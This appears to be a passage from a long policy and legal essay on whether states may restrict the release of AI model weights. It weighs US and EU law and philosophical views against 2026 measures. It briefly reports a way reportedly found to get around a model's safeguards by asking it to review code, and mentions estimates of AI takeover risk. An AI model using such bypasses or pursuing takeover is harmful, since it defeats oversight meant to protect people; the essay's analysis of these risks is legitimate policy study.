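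The complaint is a good reason to want independent estimates, but a decision made without numbers still rests on guesses. The board's members voted 12 to 6 without publishing any probabilities, so outsiders could not tell how far apart the two groups were. If each had said how likely misuse was and how many lives better surveillance might save, critics could have challenged the weakest figure. Officials can also publish the figure at which their verdict would change, such as the one in 21,000 in the example, and ask people with no stake in the result whether the true figure is higher or lower.

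### Putting a price on liberty

Valuing a laboratory's freedom to post a file at 80 lives may seem absurd. Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, a critique of Posner's formula, concluded that economic reasoning can help people who decide constitutional questions, but only if they keep its limits in mind. One limit here is that no market or experiment will reveal the right value of *L*, so somebody has to choose it.

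But everyone who permits a risky publication makes such a choice. The threshold of 10,000 deaths considered for a side-constraint also implies that freedom to publish is worth some number of lives, and a much larger one. The only ways to avoid putting a value on liberty are to allow every release whatever its consequences or to forbid every release that carries any risk.

A more serious worry is that liberty means little if officials recalculate its value whenever they dislike a publication. A legislature can address much of this worry by fixing *L* and the burden of proof in advance for a whole class of models. It can also exclude some harms from the left side, such as harm that people suffer because a model persuaded them of something. A laboratory would then know, before paying for training, which test results would require it to keep the weights private.

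## How courts and legislatures set the strength of the freedom

American constitutional law comes close to a threshold constraint when officials try to stop a publication in advance, while European law weighs the freedom to publish against other interests in almost every case. Neither system settles the moral question, because a constitution may protect a reckless release and a valid statute may forbid one that people ought to be free to make. But lawyers in both systems have had to decide how much evidence officials need, who rules when experts disagree and how long a restriction may last, which are questions philosophers have said little about.

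### The presumption against prior restraint

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers for printing scandalous material, but accepted that the government could still stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the Court to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court refused, and two justices in the majority would have required proof that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher, who study which AI rules would survive in court, treat this as the test for an order that forbids publication.

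A judge who applies the test does not weigh the harm against the value of the publication, so if the danger is below the required level, the government loses even when the publication is worth little. This is a threshold constraint, but meeting the threshold depends on more than the number of deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people would not meet it, because the attack is unlikely and a stranger would first have to prepare it. Publishing a list of sailing dates might lead to far fewer deaths and still meet it.

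The test therefore keeps tiny chances of enormous harms from justifying restrictions, since imagining more deaths doesn't make an improbable attack certain. But it would also stop officials from blocking a release with a one-in-five chance of leading to a disaster. Mark and Scher think a court would want hard evidence like the government had about nuclear weapons, and in 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration of what AI could destroy.

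### The hydrogen-bomb article

A judge once blocked an article for fear of a catastrophe. In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a government file. On March 9, after hearing both sides, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article, and on March 26 it issued a longer-lasting injunction.

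Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He also saw no reason readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but a mistake in its favor might lead to a nuclear war that left nobody alive to speak. He concluded that the government had met even the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case.

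It is hard to see how the article in *The Progressive* met the test, because information that might speed up another country's weapons programme does not "surely" cause immediate damage. Judge Warren seems to have accepted a lower probability because the possible harm was so great, as Feinberg's rule about gravity would allow. A judge who believes that a catastrophe is possible may weigh the harms even when the test is designed to prevent that.

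In June, the court heard the defendants' motion to lift the injunction in a closed hearing, and the injunction stayed in place. That September, another newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Progressive published Morland's article in November, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on Warren's decision, so it does not bind other judges.

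The restraint lasted about six months and ended because someone else published. An order against one AI laboratory would likewise become pointless once another developer released an equally capable model. The government would also have a weaker case from the start if Chinese developers had already released a similar model.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

American judges usually apply one of two tests to a law that restricts speech in general terms. They apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its subject or message. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and it rarely succeeds. Judges apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that apply regardless of what people say. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in televised public service announcements would face strict scrutiny, while a ban on broadcasting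 any public service announcement after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny.

To pass intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict speech more than that interest requires. The last condition does not require the government to choose the measure that restricts speech least, as Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out in Lawfare.

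The level of scrutiny courts would apply to a rule on weights depends partly on whether judges regard weights as speech, and partly on how they describe the rule. A safety test may check whether a model will write instructions for making a pathogen. Mark and Scher think a court could decide that such a test restricts content, even if officials care only about what an attacker could do with the instructions. Salib and his co-authors expect intermediate scrutiny, because the rule would target what the weights enable people to do. Paradis, who regards language models as pure speech, expects strict scrutiny.

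If Congress imposed a six-month ban on releasing any model that gives novices significant help in making a pathogen, the ban would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important interests, so preventing mass death would surely count. The ban would also apply regardless of the opinions in the model's output, and the laboratory could still publish papers and offer the model as a hosted service.

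Strict scrutiny would be much harder to pass, although few judges would deny that preventing mass death is a compelling interest. The laboratory's lawyers would ask why Congress had not first required every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. They would also argue that the law would leave the danger in place if anyone could download an equally helpful model from abroad. Evidence about marginal risk would then affect whether the law is constitutional, because a rule that stops little misuse is badly tailored.

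Salib and his co-authors applied intermediate scrutiny to California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as help with weapons that cause mass casualties. Developers who could not certify this would have had to take precautions that were probably impossible with open weights. Salib and his co-authors thought the bill would survive because it restricted release only when the developer could not certify the model, but would fail if California rejected every certificate without reading it or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. So even intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test, gives some protection against a ban disguised as a safety rule.

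Mark and Scher think some restrictions could survive strict scrutiny too. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which an American group wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to Kurdish and Tamil organisations that the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court let the government forbid the teaching, partly because any help might free resources for violence, and did not require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous open model would also give attackers resources they lack.

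The comparison has a serious weakness, because a laboratory that posts weights for everyone does not coordinate with anyone. The law in *Holder* covered help that people gave in coordination with a listed organisation or under its direction, and the Court stressed that they could still speak independently. Some users of the weights may be terrorists, but a newspaper may also have terrorists among its readers without coordinating with them.

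Mark and Scher also cite rulings on software that does practical work. One court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although the engineer argued that code is speech. They list a dispute over printable guns as well, but Huang (2022), in *3D Printed Speech*, gives reasons to be cautious about it. In May 2013, the Texas group Defense Distributed posted the design of a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable printer could make. The State Department ordered the group to take the files down within days, after more than 100,000 downloads. The group sued two years later, calling the order a prior restraint.

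The appeals court refused to suspend the order while the case continued, citing the public interest in national security, but did not decide whether the files were protected speech. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the group publish. Twenty-one state attorneys general then sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the release. Whether the files were protected speech was still undecided when Huang wrote in 2022. Huang would treat them as speech but let the government restrict some of them under a less demanding test. The courts' reluctance to rule is a poor basis for predicting how they would treat weights, but it shows that judges may leave a restriction in force for years without deciding whether it is constitutional.

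### A licence with safeguards

In the 1960s, Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court stressed the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints and overturned his conviction, but it allowed film licensing under three conditions. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any restraint before a judge rules may only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest time that sound procedure allows. The courts must also reach a final decision promptly. Without these conditions, a censor could defeat a film through delay, because many exhibitors would drop it rather than pay for a long lawsuit.

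In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Congress could then act without waiting for the courts to answer that question. The *Freedman* conditions are the obvious protections to start with. For example, Congress might give the licensing agency 30 days to test a model. To block the release after that, the agency would have to persuade a judge that the model exceeded a published danger level, and the judge would have another 30 days to rule. If either missed its deadline, the laboratory could publish the weights.

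The conditions suit films better than weights. If a board of censors misses its deadline, the public sees a film that a court might later have banned, but if an agency runs out of time halfway through a biological test, a dangerous model becomes permanently available. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge extend the deadline once, on evidence that the first results were alarming. Officials would also struggle to meet the burden of proof unless the law made the laboratory give them access to the model and the test results, most of which it holds.

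Congress might not have to include all these conditions. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for events in its parks without meeting the *Freedman* conditions, because the permits did not depend on what people said there. The city still needed clear standards and had to let applicants go to court. If judges treated a licence for weights the same way, laboratories would have the stronger protections only if Congress chose to grant them, so Vagle's advice would matter more.

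American officials had already applied pressure without such protections. When the White House made a request to Anthropic in 2026, it had no specific power to block a model, no fixed danger levels and no law supporting the request, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but would have risked worsening its relations with the government. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

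Such pressure can be unlawful even when it is informal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission could not ban books but wrote to distributors about the ones it disliked. The Supreme Court treated the letters as an unconstitutional prior restraint. But this protects only publishers who are willing to sue, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

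Mark and Scher argue that a formal licence would need a new statute. They rely mainly on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. They find no existing law that clearly lets an agency block the publication of weights.

The agency would then have to write rules. The White House may review a major rule for up to 90 days before the public comments on it and up to 90 more afterwards. With a 60-day comment period, review and comment could take up to 240 days, plus the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. In most of the 2026 measurements, open models caught up with closed ones faster than that, so a rule that named particular test scores could be out of date by the time it took effect. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt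 the agency from some of these steps. The exceptions for emergencies, military matters and foreign affairs might also shorten the process.

Mark and Scher are fairly confident that courts would accept a careful licensing law. But in a note in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the group that supervised their work calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside the group's expertise. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

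### What export law leaves alone

American export rules have protected publishers of model weights more firmly than any court has. The Commerce Department's rules generally do not cover "published" technology or software, meaning technology or software made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further.

In January 2025, the Biden administration brought model weights under these rules for the first time. With some exceptions, companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). It did not cover published weights, so a company might have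 needed a licence to send a file to one customer abroad but not to post the same file publicly. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

For anyone worried about misuse, the exemption was perverse. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that it made the rule largely symbolic. Someone who values free publication can defend the exemption, because posting a file informs the public and a private sale does not. The essay also holds that every open-weight model qualifies automatically, but WilmerHale more cautiously says that this depends on the licence. A developer that lets people download a model but forbids them to pass it on has not published the weights in the required sense.

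The exclusion can also change. Since 2020, the export rules have covered gun-making files posted online in a format ready for a printer or machine tool. People may still publish explanations of how the gun works. The Commerce Department could try to add a similar exception for dangerous weights, which are also ready for a machine to use. It would then have to defend the exception in court, and enforcement would remain difficult. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

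### Proportionality in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on the freedom of scientific research, although Article 13 is worded like a side-constraint: "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." Under Article 52, any limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also serve a genuine public interest or protect other people's rights.

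Under Article 13, a laboratory can argue that sharing weights is part of doing research, without having to show that weights are speech, as it would in the United States. A university group that releases a model so that others can check its results has a good claim, while a company that releases one to win customers from a rival has a weaker claim and would have to rely more on its freedom to conduct a business.

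European judges first identify the legitimate aim of a limit on a freedom. They then ask whether the limit is suitable (it helps to achieve the aim) and necessary (no milder measure would work as well). Finally, they ask whether its harm is excessive compared with its benefit. A six-month delay in releasing a pathogen model would be unsuitable if attackers could download an equally capable one elsewhere, and unnecessary if screening DNA orders protected people just as well. The necessity requirement is stricter than American intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the government to choose the mildest measure.

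The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, allows prior restraints but examines them with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it considered injunctions that had stopped two newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The court accepted the injunctions up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States. It held that keeping them in force after that violated freedom of expression, because the information was no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a lawful restriction on releasing weights might become unlawful once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model.

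### Alexy's weight formula

The last stage of proportionality can look like a judge's hunch. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that it has a rational structure, and expressed that structure as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the freedom that the state wants to limit, and the bottom line describes the interest it wants to protect.

- *I₁* is how seriously the measure interferes with the freedom, and *I₂* is how seriously the other interest would suffer without the measure. Alexy scores a light interference as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4.
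- *A₁* and *A₂* are the abstract weights of the two principles, or how much each matters apart from the case at hand. If they are equal, they cancel out.
- *R₁* and *R₂* are how reliable the assumptions on each side are. Reliable assumptions score 1, plausible ones ½, and those that are merely not evidently false ¼.

The freedom takes priority if the result is above 1, and the state may restrict it if the result is below 1. At exactly 1, Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature. One of his examples is the health warning on cigarette packets. The warning interferes only lightly with the manufacturers' freedom, while smoking seriously damages health, so with reliable evidence the result is ¼ and the state may require the warning.

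The table below applies the formula to the release of model weights. It treats a six-month delay as a moderate interference, a permanent ban as a serious one and a catastrophic attack as a serious harm. It gives both principles the same abstract weight and assumes that the restriction's effect on the laboratory is known.

| Evidence that release would lead to a catastrophe | Six-month delay | Permanent ban |
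|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 2: release | 4: release |
| Plausible | 1: legislature decides | 2: release |
| Reliable | ½: delay allowed | 1: legislature decides |

The state therefore needs better evidence for a ban than for a delay, as it should. If human life has twice the abstract weight of scientific freedom, every figure halves. Plausible evidence is then enough for a delay, and reliable evidence makes a permanent ban permissible.

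The scale doesn't separate catastrophes from much smaller disasters. A fire that kills ten people and a pandemic that kills ten million are both "serious", so both score 4. Alexy could add finer grades, but then somebody would have to decide how many times worse the pandemic is, as in the inequality for a weighty factor. Reliability is different from probability. Officials may have excellent evidence that a release carries a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. R₂ is then 1 because the evidence is reliable, and a judge has to lower I₂ to account for the low probability. Otherwise the judge would be treating a well-measured small risk as a certainty.

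The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that rights lose their power to act as a fire wall against public goals if judges may balance them against those goals. Alexy's scoring partly answers this objection, because a restriction becomes much harder to justify as it becomes more severe. But a sufficiently weighty interest could still outweigh any interference, so the formula does not provide an absolute right to publish.

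### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts models into classes, which settles much of the balance between openness and risk in advance. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, the design and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

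A model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses that risk. The developer may argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so an open model trained with that many would lose the exemption.

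Above the threshold, developers must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The duty to prevent theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. The Act does not require a licence before release, but the Commission may order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order would do much only if it came before release. A developer may therefore have to keep the weights private if it cannot otherwise reduce a serious risk.

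The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger. A small model trained on biological data may be more useful to an attacker than a much larger one that writes good prose. But with a threshold based on operations, developers can work out in advance whether a model will be covered, and officials cannot bring it under the rule merely because they dislike what it writes about politics.

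### Where each system stops weighing

The American test for orders against publication and Europe's protection of the essence of a right both work as constraints. The American test can protect a single article against almost any forecast of harm. The European protection would rarely prevent a restriction on releasing a single model, because the essence of scientific freedom would probably be at stake only if a state did something as drastic as forbidding AI researchers to publish at all.

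The *Freedman* conditions are also constraints, though only on procedure. Officials may not keep a publisher waiting indefinitely, however dangerous they believe the publication to be, but a judge may still let them stop it. Courts applying intermediate scrutiny or the later stages of proportionality weigh the freedom against competing interests. The exclusions in American export law and the AI Act look like constraints to a developer, who can rely on them without proving that a release does more good than harm. But they bind officials only while the rules stay the same, and those with the power to change the rules can do so if they decide that the risk has grown.

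American judges do much of their weighing of free speech against government interests when they choose which legal test to apply. A laboratory would have stronger protection in the United States than in Europe if judges treated an order to withhold weights as an order to suppress an article. If they instead treated weights as a tool and applied intermediate scrutiny, the laboratory might have weaker protection than in Europe, because European officials would still have to show that no milder measure would work as well.

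## What each view says about particular restrictions

Five views cover most of the positions people take on restricting open weights. An absolutist holds that releasing weights is publishing, and that the state may never order anyone to withhold or withdraw a publication. Someone who accepts a threshold constraint makes an exception when the harm is large enough. A third group uses the Harm Principle to exclude some reasons for restriction, such as protecting users from themselves, and then weighs the rest against the freedom to publish. People who favor plain weighing also give that freedom extra weight, but they count every consequence, including the profits of domestic companies. On the fifth view, weights are tools, so releasing them is an ordinary liberty that the state may limit for ordinary reasons if it also considers the people who need such tools.

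A threshold constraint can't be used to judge a restriction until somebody sets the threshold. To use invented figures, the constraint might be overridden only if a restriction would remove at least a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 or more deaths.

### Five restrictions from 2026

The table shows whether the state may impose each of five measures that American officials or legislators adopted or considered in 2026.

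| Measure | Absolute constraint | Threshold constraint | Harm Principle, then weighing | Plain weighing | Weights as tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order on two closed models | No, if answering users is publishing | No, on the same condition | No, on the known evidence | No, on the known evidence | Only with better evidence |
| Ban on US firms using Chinese open models | No, if the freedom covers readers | No, on the same condition | No | Probably not | No, if users' claims count |
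| Voluntary review before launch | Yes, if developers can refuse | Yes, if developers can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory tests that can block release | No | Only for models above the threshold | Yes, for dangerous abilities | Yes, if they prevent enough harm | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No, where it controls release | Only for systems above the threshold | Depends on the risk | Depends on the risk | Yes, with good evidence |

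### An order against closed models

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models whose weights Anthropic had never published. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that this had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised the concerns. The department withdrew the order on June 30.

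Officials did not stop Anthropic from publishing anything, so an absolutist can object to the order only if sending a model's answers to users also counts as publishing. If it does, the order violates both an absolute constraint and one with a threshold, because nothing in Anthropic's account comes near that threshold. Someone who weighs benefits against harms would ask how much danger the order removed. If attackers could get the same help from other models, it removed almost none, while every customer in the world lost access. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the evidence as weak, and officials did not publish their side, so a better-informed critic might reach a different conclusion.

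The restriction, which may have been a mistake, lasted 18 days. Officials had cut off access to the hosted model with a letter and could restore it the same way. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Everyone except the absolutist could accept that position.

### A ban on using Chinese models

In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, officials reconsidered several ideas that colleagues who favoured light regulation had blocked the year before. Axios reported that one was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would cut off American access to their models without a licence. According to The Decoder, officials also debated barring American cloud companies from doing business with the laboratories. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking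 Action* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list over claims of copying American models.

Congress was considering narrower rules by then. A House bill introduced on October 1 would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, and the Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Defense Department. Under all five views, the government may choose what it buys, since everyone else stays free to publish and run the models. Zhou thinks such rules may lead government contractors to rely less on Chinese models, which would be a drawback even though the rules would not order them to do so.

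A ban on private use would be an order to the reader, not the publisher. Someone who thinks only publishers have an absolute right would therefore have to permit such a ban. Few people would want to defend that position, because the freedom to print books is worth very little if nobody may read them, and the American cases on foreign propaganda protected people who wanted to read it.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that calling Chinese open models too risky while accepting American ones uses safety as a pretext for protectionism. If officials do mean to protect domestic firms, all five views oppose a ban on Chinese models, though some have firmer grounds than others. The absolutist opposes it whatever the motive. On the third view, Mill's treatment of competition rules it out. Plain weighing must count American laboratories' extra sales as a benefit, so it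 rejects the ban only because the companies that now use cheap Chinese models would probably lose more than the laboratories gained. A study that found the opposite could reverse that conclusion. Someone who regards weights as a product like steel would object to the ban only as much as to any other trade barrier. The version of the tools view that gives users a claim of their own has a stronger objection, because banning so many of the best open models would leave people who need privacy with much worse options.

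Officials also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, a method called distillation, and described this as theft. They continued to back open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denied the accusation, and Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much effect. Theft, if proven, would wrong a particular company and not just compete with it, so the Harm Principle would permit a remedy against Moonshot. Just Security recommends the ordinary one, a complaint to the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods. But the theft would not justify stopping anyone from using a Chinese model that its developer trained honestly.

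### Voluntary review and compulsory tests

An executive order of June 2 set up a review of the most capable models before release. The signed version gave the government 30 days of access, down from 90 in a draft, according to Lawfare. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials finished the details in early August and kept them secret. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that only makers of closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities would have to submit them, and that American open-weight models were exempt. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on October 13 and that it was unclear which models it covered.

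Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a few trusted partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. If freedom to publish is a constraint, a request that a laboratory can refuse does not violate it, but it is doubtful that laboratories could refuse this one. The think tank calls the arrangement de facto licensing and warns that a president could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. People who weigh freedom to publish against other considerations should take that danger seriously even if they favor review, because secret standards make it hard to detect when approval is refused for political reasons. The think tank wants Congress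 to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model, open or closed.

Other proposals would make testing compulsory. In June Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that fail tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In July it welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Just Security describes the Great American AI Act, a bill under which CAISI would run a network of approved auditors. It also describes a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent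 tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision.

An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, would apply such a rule to open weights. Its text on Congress.wiki defines deploying a system to include releasing it as open source. Developers who deployed a covered model without joining a federal testing programme would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

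The absolutist has to reject that rule even if every laboratory would pass the test. If a laboratory posts its weights without taking the test, the state must either do nothing, which makes the test voluntary, or punish the laboratory for publishing. She could accept tests that officials run at their own expense once the model is public. For everyone else, much depends on what a model has to do to pass. Outsiders can remove the safeguards of most open models, so a test that checked only whether the safeguards hold would fail nearly all of them, including harmless ones. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban whatever makes open models good. That accusation would be fair if Anthropic wanted such a test, but not if it wanted one that measured how much the model, with its safeguards removed, would add to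 what attackers can already do.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, raised a different objection, that America was creating approval requirements China would never adopt. His objection concerns how much misuse testing can prevent, so it matters most to people who weigh the freedom to publish against the risk of misuse. Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons. Just Security proposes allowing foreign models into the American market only if they pass testing, and notes that China already screens every model offered to its public. Such a rule could protect American customers from a faulty model, but an attacker could still download the weights from a foreign repository.

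### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written its rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

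Most of the bill is about building AI, and a freedom to publish does not obviously include a freedom to build what one wants to publish. Newspapers, for example, may not tap telephones to get a story. An absolutist about publication could therefore accept the ban on development and reject only the approval requirement, at least for weights. Nozick's kind of absolutist would reject both, because training a model is not an attack on anyone.

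A threshold constraint gives more support to one half of the definition than to the other. A system that could disempower humanity threatens far more than 10,000 deaths, so the state may forbid it if the chance of that is high enough. But a system may match people at a broad range of tasks without being especially dangerous, and the pause would apply to advanced work of every kind. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The definition also includes systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, which would restrict open models more than closed ones, since anyone can modify open models.

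People who weigh the freedom to publish against other interests can't settle the matter by principle. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30 per cent, as Ryan Greenblatt does, and thinks a pause would lower it substantially should accept very large losses elsewhere. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would mostly see delayed medicines and a bill that binds only Americans, although the bill does direct the government to seek international agreements.

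### Six constructed cases

Real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about principle. In the cases below, everyone accepts the same invented figures, so the remaining disagreements are about principle. The table again shows whether, under each view, the state may impose the restriction.

| Restriction | Absolute constraint | Threshold constraint | Harm Principle, then weighing | Plain weighing | Weights as tools |
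|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model that helps novices make a biological weapon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding it when an equivalent is public | No | No | No | No | Only under a general rule |
| Withholding a model with a tiny chance of vast harm | No | No | Only if evidence supports the figure | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressing a paper on the method | No | Rarely | Only if it is cheap to follow | Only if it is cheap to follow | Not as a tool |
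| 60-day delay for testing | No | Yes, if judged as a policy | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes |
| Takedown after release | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Weapon-level help.** Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and no existing open model can do nearly as much. Releasing it would raise the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people by 5 percentage points, which amounts to 50,000 expected deaths a year. An order to withhold it for six months would stop half of the misuse in that period. That would prevent 12,500 expected deaths and lower the chance of such an attack by about 1.25 percentage points, just above the threshold. If the order's harm, including lost benefits and liberty, is equivalent to 120 deaths, every view except the absolutist's permits it. For the third view, this assumes one of the wider readings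 of Mill, because Tunick's narrow reading would exclude harm that an attacker chooses to do.

The absolutist can accept all these figures and still refuse to restrict the release. She can urge the state to screen DNA orders and stockpile vaccines, and she may let it offer the laboratory money to keep the weights private, because an offer doesn't force anyone. Paying would probably encourage other laboratories to build something dangerous and ask for money too. If the laboratory turns down the offer, she must let it publish.

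**An equivalent is already public.** Suppose a foreign developer posted an equally helpful model last month. The order would then prevent almost nothing, so those who weigh competing interests agree with the absolutist that the laboratory may publish. Someone who treats weights as tools might still apply a general licensing rule to this model, just as a state requires even careful gun owners to have a licence, but would have no reason to single it out.

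The agreement depends on what counts as an equivalent model. If the foreign model needs eight specialised processors and the new one runs on a laptop, many more attackers could use the new one, even though both give the same answers. A rule that lets every laboratory release a model once somebody has published an equivalent also rewards the least careful developer, and a laboratory might quietly help a foreign partner publish first. People who weigh the freedom to publish against the risks can count that incentive against the rule, but it doesn't matter to absolutists, because their argument never relied on an equivalent model being available.

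**A tiny chance of vast harm.** Suppose a release has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and an order restricting it would remove that chance but lead to 120 deaths. The order prevents 800 expected deaths, so plain weighing permits it. The threshold constraint forbids it because the chance is far below 1 per cent. On the third view, the answer depends on where the figure comes from. Mill lets society act on a definite risk of damage, and a small risk can be definite if people can investigate it, as physicists did before the first atomic test. A number made up to express worry would not justify the order. Plain weighing would be better if it adopted the same rule of evidence, but comparing harms and benefits does not in itself require that rule.

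**A paper without the weights.** The laboratory keeps its model private and publishes an article explaining how it trained it. Readers who want the model must still repeat the training, and if that costs $50 million, few attackers will manage it. If the article instead explains how to give an existing open model the same dangerous ability for $1,000, it is close to Scanlon's recipe for nerve gas. People who weigh the harms of publication against its benefits may then suppress the article for much the same reasons as the weights. They should demand a stronger case, though, because suppressing a paper also prevents other researchers from testing its claims. Under a threshold constraint, the $1,000 method would have to meet the same 1 per cent test.

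On the tools view, a paper is not a tool, so the article gets more protection than the weights even when both would help an attacker equally. The view doesn't settle how strong that protection is, so someone who holds it about weights still has to choose one of the other four views about papers. If a technical method counts as an opinion, Jacobson's reading of Mill would bar officials from restricting the article, however harmful it might be.

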